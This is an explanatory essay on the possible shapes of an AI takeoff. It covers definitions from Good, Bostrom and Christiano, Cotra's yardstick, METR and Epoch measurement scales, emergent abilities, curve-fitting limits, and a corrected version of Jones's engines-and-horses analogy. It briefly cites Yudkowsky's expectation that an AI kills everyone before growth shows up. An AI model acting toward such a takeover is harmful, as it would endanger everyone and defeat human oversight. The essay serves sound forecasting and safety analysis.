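# The shape of AI takeoff: a late rapid transition, steady exponential growth or a slow tail

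## What shapes could an AI takeoff have?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The term is also used for the period in which AI goes from having large effects on the world to having transformative ones. Forecasters have argued about takeoff since the 1960s. Much of the argument is about dates, especially the year in which machines will match people at most intellectual work. Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. Progress might follow a steady trend that ends in a rapid change, keep growing at the same percentage rate, or slow down before machines can do everything that people do. Two forecasters who agree on the year of human-level AI can therefore still expect very different worlds five years later.

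### From Good's explosion to Christiano's test

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would more likely than not build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He said little about the shape of the takeoff. His argument gives a reason for growth to feed on itself but no figure for how long each round would take, so the whole chain could take an afternoon or a century.

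In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first machine of roughly human level and one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments could respond to a slow takeoff but could do almost nothing during a fast one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because more effort would go into AI after it reached human level and each further improvement would probably get easier. *Superintelligence 6* does not accept this, and a comment under the guide gives one reason: developers would already have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware, on the way to human level.

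Measuring a takeoff in clock time also requires a starting point. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues competing uses of the term, reports the researcher Tobias Baumann's objection that AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others, so there may be no single day on which it reaches human level.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of world output. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two. A takeoff that fails either condition is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas today's rate of roughly 3 percent doubles output in about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval without modern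 precedent. In a fast one, growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent "without stopping at 30%/year", as Christiano wrote in the essay he and Yudkowsky discussed line by line in 2021. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls it "no takeoff" if output never doubles within a year.

The factor of four is a fairly demanding standard. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found candidates only in prehistory, between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would therefore break a pattern that held through the industrial revolution.

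However, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI can improve gradually and still leave world output almost unchanged until very late. Christiano's reply gives the arithmetic, treating the economy as human output, held at 1, plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output had climbed from almost nothing to 1, so the total had very nearly doubled, and with a little human growth the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only half in the previous four years, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew exponentially at a steady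 rate throughout.

Christiano accepted the point. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent, his estimate when he wrote his essay, to 40 to 50 percent, though he placed nearly all of that on cases close to the boundary. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than the simple sum allows, which would make growth rise earlier and the takeoff slower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, objects for a different reason. He expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone, so the takeoff would never appear in economic data.

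### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Christiano described a slow takeoff as one in which AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". The impact comes sooner because AI speeds up research before it reaches human level. Suppose human-level AI is ten years of work away at today's pace. If AI contributes nothing until the work is finished, it reaches human level in year ten, and progress jumps from there. If half-finished AI doubles the pace of research, the second half of the work takes two and a half years instead of five, and AI reaches human level after seven and a half. If the help begins earlier still, the gradual curve lies above the sudden one at every date. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same comparison on Bostrom's diagram, where a curve that accelerates steadily before human level gets there earlier than one that accelerates only on reaching it.

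Yudkowsky calls this comparison disingenuous. He says the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence comes within reach, and that an honest graph would show the "slow" line starting a little before the "fast" one peaks, and peaking later. He is right that the claim is conditional, since the gradual curve is higher at every date only if both curves start with the same amount of work remaining, and people who expect a sudden takeoff often think much less work remains. But that condition is a natural one for comparing shapes, and under it the word "slow" is misleading because the gradual takeoff is always further along.

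*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have more years to prepare. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Several people who replied wanted to drop such pairs and state a starting point, an end point and the time between them, because a "slow" takeoff means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

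One reply gives an example that distinguishes a takeoff's date, duration and smoothness. In it, AI able to transform the economy needs a training run of 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations, and superintelligence needs one of 10³⁴. Both could be a long way off, but as developers scaled up, the two might arrive only a year apart, with no jump in between. That takeoff would be late, short and smooth, so neither "slow" nor "fast" describes it well.

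### Three curves from one starting point

The simplest of the three shapes is exponential growth, in which capability, A, grows by a constant percentage. Its equation is dA/dt = kA, where dA/dt is the speed at which A changes and k is fixed. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the writer most associated with smooth exponentials. In a slow tail, progress slows or levels off near the end. The standard model is the logistic curve, an S-curve that begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/100). In a late transition, a steady trend ends in a rapid change. Feedback can cause this if greater capability speeds up further progress, as in dA/dt = kA^1.2. Because the power is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises.

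If all three curves start at A = 1 with k = 0.5 a year, the exponential is e^(0.5t), the logistic is 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.5t)) and the feedback curve is (1 − 0.1t)^(−5), with t in years.

| Year | Plain exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Feedback, power 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 32 |
| 7 | 33 | 25 | 412 |
| 9 | 90 | 48 | 100,000 |

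After one year, the highest and lowest figures are about 3 percent apart, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI capability. After five years, the feedback curve is well above the others, but the exponential and the logistic still differ by only a tenth. The logistic reaches half its ceiling shortly after year 9 and then falls far behind the exponential. By year 15, the logistic is at 95 and the exponential is at about 1,800.

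The feedback curve's first doubling takes 1.3 years, and each later doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The formula therefore reaches infinity in year 10, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. The power of 1.2 is only an illustration, and whether AI research has feedback this strong is a contested empirical question.

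### Late transitions

People use "discontinuity" for several events that look alike afterwards. Suppose that A follows the plain exponential for five years and stands at 12.

It might then jump from level 12 to level 90 overnight because someone found a missing piece. The old trend would have reached 90 only in year 9, so the jump is worth four years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity this way, by how many years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes one way a jump could happen, in which AI is like a machine that lacks a few gears. Its example is copying a whole human brain into software, where a project that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less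 than 99 percent of the abilities of a finished one.

Alternatively, the growth rate might change abruptly. In year 5, k rises from 0.5 to 2 without a jump in A, and A reaches 90 a year later. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts this as a discontinuity and finds two such changes in Bostrom's diagram, one at human level and one at the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson expects such a change without runaway feedback. He thinks AI would move the economy to a much faster exponential, with output doubling in weeks or months, much as farming and industry sped up growth earlier.

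The feedback curve in the table also passes 90 just before year 6, but it has no jump or break. It looks sudden only when plotted over a much longer period. World output over the past ten thousand years is the usual example. One accelerating curve fits it fairly well, yet the industrial revolution looks sudden on a chart marked in millennia. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast".

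These cases differ in how much warning they give people who have to prepare. In all of them, A reaches about 90 by about year 6. On the feedback curve, A is already at 32 in year 5, compared with 12 on the old trend, and an observer could have seen the gap grow over several years. Before a jump or a break, an observer watching only A would see no warning. This is also why *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump near human level and an explosion through self-improvement as separate questions, with all four combinations possible. It interprets Yudkowsky as expecting both and Christiano as expecting only the explosion.

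### Slow tails

The slow tail is just as ambiguous. In the logistic curve, AI capability itself reaches a ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, describes a camp that expects something close to this. They think AI will stall short of general intelligence until someone finds a better approach, however much computing power developers add to present methods.

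Progress can slow to a tail even if AI ability has no ceiling, because some tasks may remain hard to automate. If AI does 95 percent of the work on a project instantly, and people take as long as ever to do the last 5 percent, the project goes twenty times faster, and further improvements in the AI's share can't speed it up more. Sarma and colleagues report a related position, that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligent AI. The delay would come from diminishing returns, or from the need for hardware, data and theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up.

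In the slow-adoption case, machines can do the work, but law, liability, factories and habit delay their use. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are old by the field's standards, and some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, which is known to affect the answers. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that many respondents were considering more than technical ability.

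The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effects on the world grow. The two can have different shapes. A late rapid transition inside the laboratories could accompany a slow tail in the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, since outsiders would see little until the developers chose to deploy.

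### The same date, different aftermaths

Forecasts of human-level AI within five or ten years are no longer unusual, even among people who do not worry much about its dangers. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that these people expect such AI soon but expect it to transform the world very late or never. To make the disagreement explicit, she proposes a measure that avoids the words "superintelligence" and "slow". She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress these fields would then make in each calendar year, counted at their average pace over the past twenty years or so.

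In the view Cotra calls fast takeoff, AI speeds up technological progress only a little for some months while AI improves AI through software. The speedup then becomes enormous, and technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. In the view she calls slow takeoff, the feedback needs machines that can also build the chips, the factories and the rest of the physical supply chain. The speedup starts to grow before 2028 and keeps growing for some years after, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Others expect no takeoff. They think AI will make research modestly faster, or merely maintain a pace that would otherwise have dropped. Some of them expect it to sustain economic growth of 2 percent a year in the leading economies for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point.

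The yardstick also distinguishes the three shapes. If technology has been improving exponentially, a reading that stays at one means that the old exponential continues, and a reading that falls below one means a slow tail. A reading that rises to ten and stays there means that growth has jumped to a new, faster exponential, and one that keeps climbing means growth with feedback. Cotra's "fast" and "slow" views are therefore both late transitions, and they have more in common with each other than either has with the sceptics' view.

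A good deal of policy depends on the yardstick's value. At one, a country that leads in AI by six months has a technological lead of half a year. At 400, its lead is two centuries, which raises a serious question about whether it could impose its will on everyone else. A deliberate slowdown also looks pointless to someone who expects a value near one, but urgent to someone who expects hundreds.

Cotra fixes the start date at 2028 only to make the views comparable. People who expect a slower takeoff also tend to expect it to start later. She adds that forecasters with the shortest timelines, a year or two, often use "AGI" to mean something milder than others do. This makes their takeoff look longer than it is, because they measure it from an easier milestone.

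## What can a graph of AI progress show?

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to build a scale before they can graph progress, and the scale they choose strongly affects the shape of the curve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scores of the best AI models of recent years rise in nearly a straight line. On the time-horizon graph published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, many of the same models follow a steep exponential curve. The two graphs come from nearly the same formula, even though they seem to conflict.

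### How Epoch AI builds its index

Most measurements of AI start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Early models all score near zero on it, and a few years later the good ones all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works around this by linking benchmarks through models that took more than one. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, B's results on both make it possible to compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

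Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic S-curve. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

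A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the straight line isn't built in. The zero and the size of a point, however, are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Points do translate into odds. On ARC-AGI, for example, one more point multiplies the expected ratio of right answers to wrong ones by e^0.21, or about 1.23, wherever the model starts.

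### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do software and research tasks and times them. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

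*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits these results with the formula σ(β(log h − log t)) for the chance of success, where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has even odds on a one-hour task, odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task and odds of 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 percent chance, so the model's 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. In the real data, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

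The last step is to plot h against each model's release date. Kwa and colleagues found that h rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. These figures describe the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time, on self-contained tasks of this kind. People often misread them as the time a model spends working on its own, but a model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes much faster than a person would, as Thomas Kwa explained for METR (2026) in January.

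### One formula, two axes

METR's formula uses log h where Epoch's uses capability, and log t where Epoch's uses difficulty. Kwa and colleagues point this out in an appendix that compares their method with the statistical methods used for school examinations. Epoch plots the capability score itself, while METR plots the horizon, h, whose logarithm is the capability score. If capability rises by the same amount every year, the horizon therefore multiplies by the same factor every year.

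Ho and colleagues tested the link between capability score (C) and time horizon on models that had both measurements. They found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58). The R² is 0.85, so the score accounts for most of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Applying the formula to their scores gives the horizons below.

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula |
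|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart. On the capability scale, the halfway point between them is 2.13, about the level of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On the minutes scale, the halfway point is about an hour and a half, roughly the level of o4-mini, released in April 2025. Both graphs are correct, but half of the progress came in the last eleven months on the capability scale and in the last four on the minutes scale.

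The curve depends on how progress is measured. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the percentage of tasks that models solve in METR's main collection is enough to predict the straight-line trend in the logarithm of the horizon, so a steady gain in percentage points becomes exponential growth in hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but defines the horizon as the length of the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

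### Any rising curve can become any other

An analyst can rescale any index that has risen over time to follow any other rising curve, by replacing each value the index has reached with the height of the chosen curve on the date the index reached it. The new index ranks every model exactly as the old one did, and its graph is the chosen curve.

The three basic shapes, each starting at 1 with k = 0.5, become straight lines this way. The exponential is straight on a plot of log A, and the logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 100, is straight on a plot of log(A/(100 − A)). For the feedback curve, the quantity to plot is 1 − A^(−1/5), which rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 1 in year 10, when A becomes infinite.

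Calling AI progress "really" exponential requires a reason to treat equal distances on the axis as equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that a ten-point jump on the ECI should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. But the scale's spacing comes from the logistic formula, which Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. A different S-shaped formula might fit the benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently.

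Hours are a more familiar unit than ECI points, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By that measure, AI gained more between these two versions, some seven hours, than in its whole history up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that, and METR itself emphasizes doublings.

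Counting in doublings assumes that each one is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time it takes a human, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The paper's method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a standard version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures used.

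Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' ability scores without converting them into time. Once shifted and rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. It may be best to read METR's graph as a graph of ability with hours marked on the vertical axis. They do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

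An AI's time horizon can become infinite without a sudden jump in its ability. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do tasks of any length at the required success rate has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If such a system arrives, the graph must bend upwards and go vertical on that date, even if ability was rising in a straight line and had passed the level at which a task's length stops mattering. A vertical line on this graph would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

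### What survives a change of scale

Stretching the axis cannot change the order of events or the number of months between two named milestones. The order and timing are enough to answer some questions about takeoff, such as whether AI can do most AI research before or after it can run a chip factory.

Comparing an index's current pace with its past pace is also meaningful. If an index gained 10 points a year and now gains 20, its rate has doubled, whatever the scale's zero and unit. Epoch's *FAQ* treats only such relative changes in slope as meaningful. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ratio, and can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. But if the stretching is smooth, it cannot create or remove a sharp kink at a particular date.

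A kink in a graph of AI progress still needs explaining, because it may come from the way progress is measured. A series of AI models that improved steadily would cross Nguyen and Fithian's flat region quickly, so its time horizon would seem to jump from 2 minutes to 30. METR's tasks also come from separate collections that meet at about one minute, where Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates. Kinks in two indices in the same year are weaker evidence of a real change if test designers had changed the mix of tests in both.

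Measuring AI's effects on the world avoids most of these problems, since dollars, software flaws and theorems have a true zero and can be counted. Christiano's test uses world output, and Cotra's yardstick uses years of past progress per year. According to METR's *Notes*, in August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. But such effects come late and depend on much besides AI ability, such as how many people use AI and for what. A simple count also gives a trivial theorem the same weight as a great one.

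### Emergent abilities

A scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and a dispute in the early 2020s was about this effect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, the small versions of GPT-3 got almost no short sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It seemed that larger models might acquire dangerous skills without warning.

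Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give credit only if every symbol of the answer is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a ten-symbol answer fully right is p^10.

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
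|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column will conclude that the ability appeared suddenly after a long period without progress. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump became a smooth rise. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that were all-or-nothing or close to it. The researchers also deliberately made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

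Later work suggests that the way tests are marked explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and this held under smooth scoring rules as well. Harsh marking is also sometimes appropriate, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run.

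### Exponential, S-curve or hyperbola?

Even once the axis is settled, the data may not show which curve progress is following. An S-curve grows at the rate k(1 − A/ceiling), so at a tenth of its ceiling its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. Suppose an index starts at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. It has now reached 10, and its growth rate is measured at 0.5, give or take 0.05. Three different curves fit within that error. If the true rate is 0.45, the index is on an S-curve with a ceiling of 100. If it is exactly 0.5, the index is on an exponential with no ceiling. If it is 0.55, growth has sped up as the index rose, and a feedback curve with a power of about 1.04 fits. That curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity about 48 years after the start.

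The same arithmetic makes fitted ceilings unstable. A growth rate of 0.45 implies a ceiling of 100, but 0.475 implies 200 and 0.495 implies 1,000. A slightly better or worse result from the newest model can change the fitted ceiling by a factor of ten.

METR's real error bars are much wider than those in this example. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March, Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), showed how much the estimate depends on the fit. When he altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving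 out the tasks METR has made public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The slope of the long trend is more certain than any single point on it. Many errors affect every model in the same way, as when a batch of tasks is too easy, so they shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. These shifts also affect forecasts less than errors in the slope do. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if every horizon were really half as long, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. But to tell whether the line is starting to bend, a forecaster has to look at the last few points, which have the largest errors. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it relies on estimates of how long a person would need.

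In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves to this data. One was a straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon, two could accelerate, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. One of the accelerating curves reached them in November 2027 and December 2029, and the levelling curve almost never reached either. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date stayed close to the guess he started with, so the data held almost no information about it. Kwa objected that results going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slight acceleration. Moss refitted the curves to the longer record, and they still fitted about equally well.

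In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, already in the past. They fitted the curve by minimizing its errors in minutes. Even a large proportional error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is tiny in minutes, so a few recent models largely determined the result.

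A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fit put that point around mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so it implied a ceiling near four hours. Within weeks of the paper's appearance in February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was three times that ceiling, and even the lower figure from private tasks was well above it. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast. Their S-curve failed quickly, but Moss's results support their more modest claim that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

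### False calls of a levelling-off

The blogger Scott Alexander used this S-curve as the main example in his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees with the stock reply that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but objects when people take this as a reason to expect the bend now. In one of his examples, United Nations forecasters kept predicting that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to flatten out, but the rates kept falling. In another, a long series of official forecasts showed yearly solar power installations levelling off while they continued to climb. Alexander attributes the solar forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*.

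Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, and he doesn't count the times when someone predicted a bend correctly. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s, and at that pace there would now be about 11 billion people instead of a little over 8 billion. Alexander himself cites the airspeed record as a trend that stopped, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. His examples are good evidence that it's hard to predict when a trend will bend, but weaker evidence of how long trends usually last.

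Alexander argues that the best forecast of a trend comes from understanding the process behind it, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread is known. A forecaster without that understanding should use Lindy's Law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, because we are probably seeing it at an unremarkable point in its life. If every point is equally likely, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of r/(t + r) of ending within the next r years. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, seven years before his essay. The trend then has a 2/9 chance of ending within two more years, which is his figure of 22 percent, and a one-half chance of ending within seven.

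The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the founding of the field in 1956 lowers the two-year figure to 3 percent, and counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 raises it to about 55 percent. Alexander's rule is also about when a trend will change shape, which could mean speeding up or slowing down, so it doesn't support a plateau over an explosion or the reverse.

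One published reply, *Contra Scott Alexander on Sigmoids*, ended by demanding models that specify in advance what would prove them wrong. Its sequel, mattrunchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR commits to an exponential and a doubling time but never says which observations would make it abandon the exponential rather than adjust the rate. He proposes borrowing a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. The model predicts when growth will change regime, and it predicts that growth will accelerate towards that date in a particular way, with pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. If the date passes without a change, or the pauses and spurts never appear, the model has failed.

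The demand is fair, though somewhat hard on METR, whose forecast of a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 could be proved wrong. A bigger problem with the proposed fix is that Sornette's model has seven adjustable numbers, and mattrunchey admits that METR's record is too short to estimate them properly. Moss could not get a date from the same data even with a simpler curve. A more useful point in the reply is Sornette's view that the largest events in a complex system often come from a mechanism that was not at work before. If a takeoff is such an event, no curve fitted to earlier data could predict it, and forecasters would have to look for the mechanism itself.

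## How can steady improvement end in a sudden change?

Steady improvement can end in a sudden change even if AI never speeds up AI research. This can happen at a threshold, when a machine that has improved at a constant pace overtakes whatever it competes with and users switch to it. It can also happen when a bottleneck clears. Machines take over a project's tasks one by one, but the project goes much faster only when they take over the last few.

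### Engines and horses

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, argued in a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 that steady improvement can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. *Horses*, the version he published that December, gives three examples: engines, chess programs and his own job. He dates the steam engine to 1700 and says engines improved by 20 percent a decade for the next 200 years. For the first 120 years, in his account, this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones concludes that engines became equivalent to horses suddenly, even though they had improved steadily.

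Jones's dates are inconsistent, because the first 120 years end in 1820, more than a century before the fall begins. If he meant 220 years, the period would end in 1920, close to the real peak. The fall was also smaller and slower than he says. The table below combines farm census counts from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules* with tractor figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

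| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | – | – |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | – | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% (1960) |

The number of horses on farms fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by nearly 90 percent. Jones also writes that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after", but 39 years later farms still had 12 percent as many horses as in 1920.

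The number of horses and mules on farms fell by a roughly constant amount each decade: 6.3 million in the 1920s, 5 million in the 1930s and 6.3 million in the 1940s. A constant yearly loss is a growing percentage of a shrinking herd, so the decline looks steeper when measured in percentages. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) describes a decline that grew steeper in this way, from 44 percent over the twenty years to 1940 to 57 percent over the eight years to 1958.

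Something close to Jones's collapse did happen, but earlier and among horses kept outside farms. Olmstead and Rhode report that there were 3.45 million of these horses in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. Their number fell 89 percent in fifteen years, with most of the drop in the last five.

### Why the farm horse lasted so long

Jones tracks the quality of engines, but a farmer cared about how many of a horse's jobs a machine could do. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the steam tractors of the late nineteenth century weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into mud and sometimes exploded. Companies sold the first petrol tractors in 1902. Henry Ford's small, cheap Fordson, which went into mass production in 1917, ploughed well and could pull a mower. But it was too heavy and low to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so farmers who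 grew those crops still needed a team of horses.

The Farmall, which went on general sale in 1925, could do that work. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932 and made tractors useful for hauling. The design had settled by about 1938, and Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses at all. But in 1940, four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules. The tractor therefore had to cross a separate threshold for each job, which took more than twenty years.

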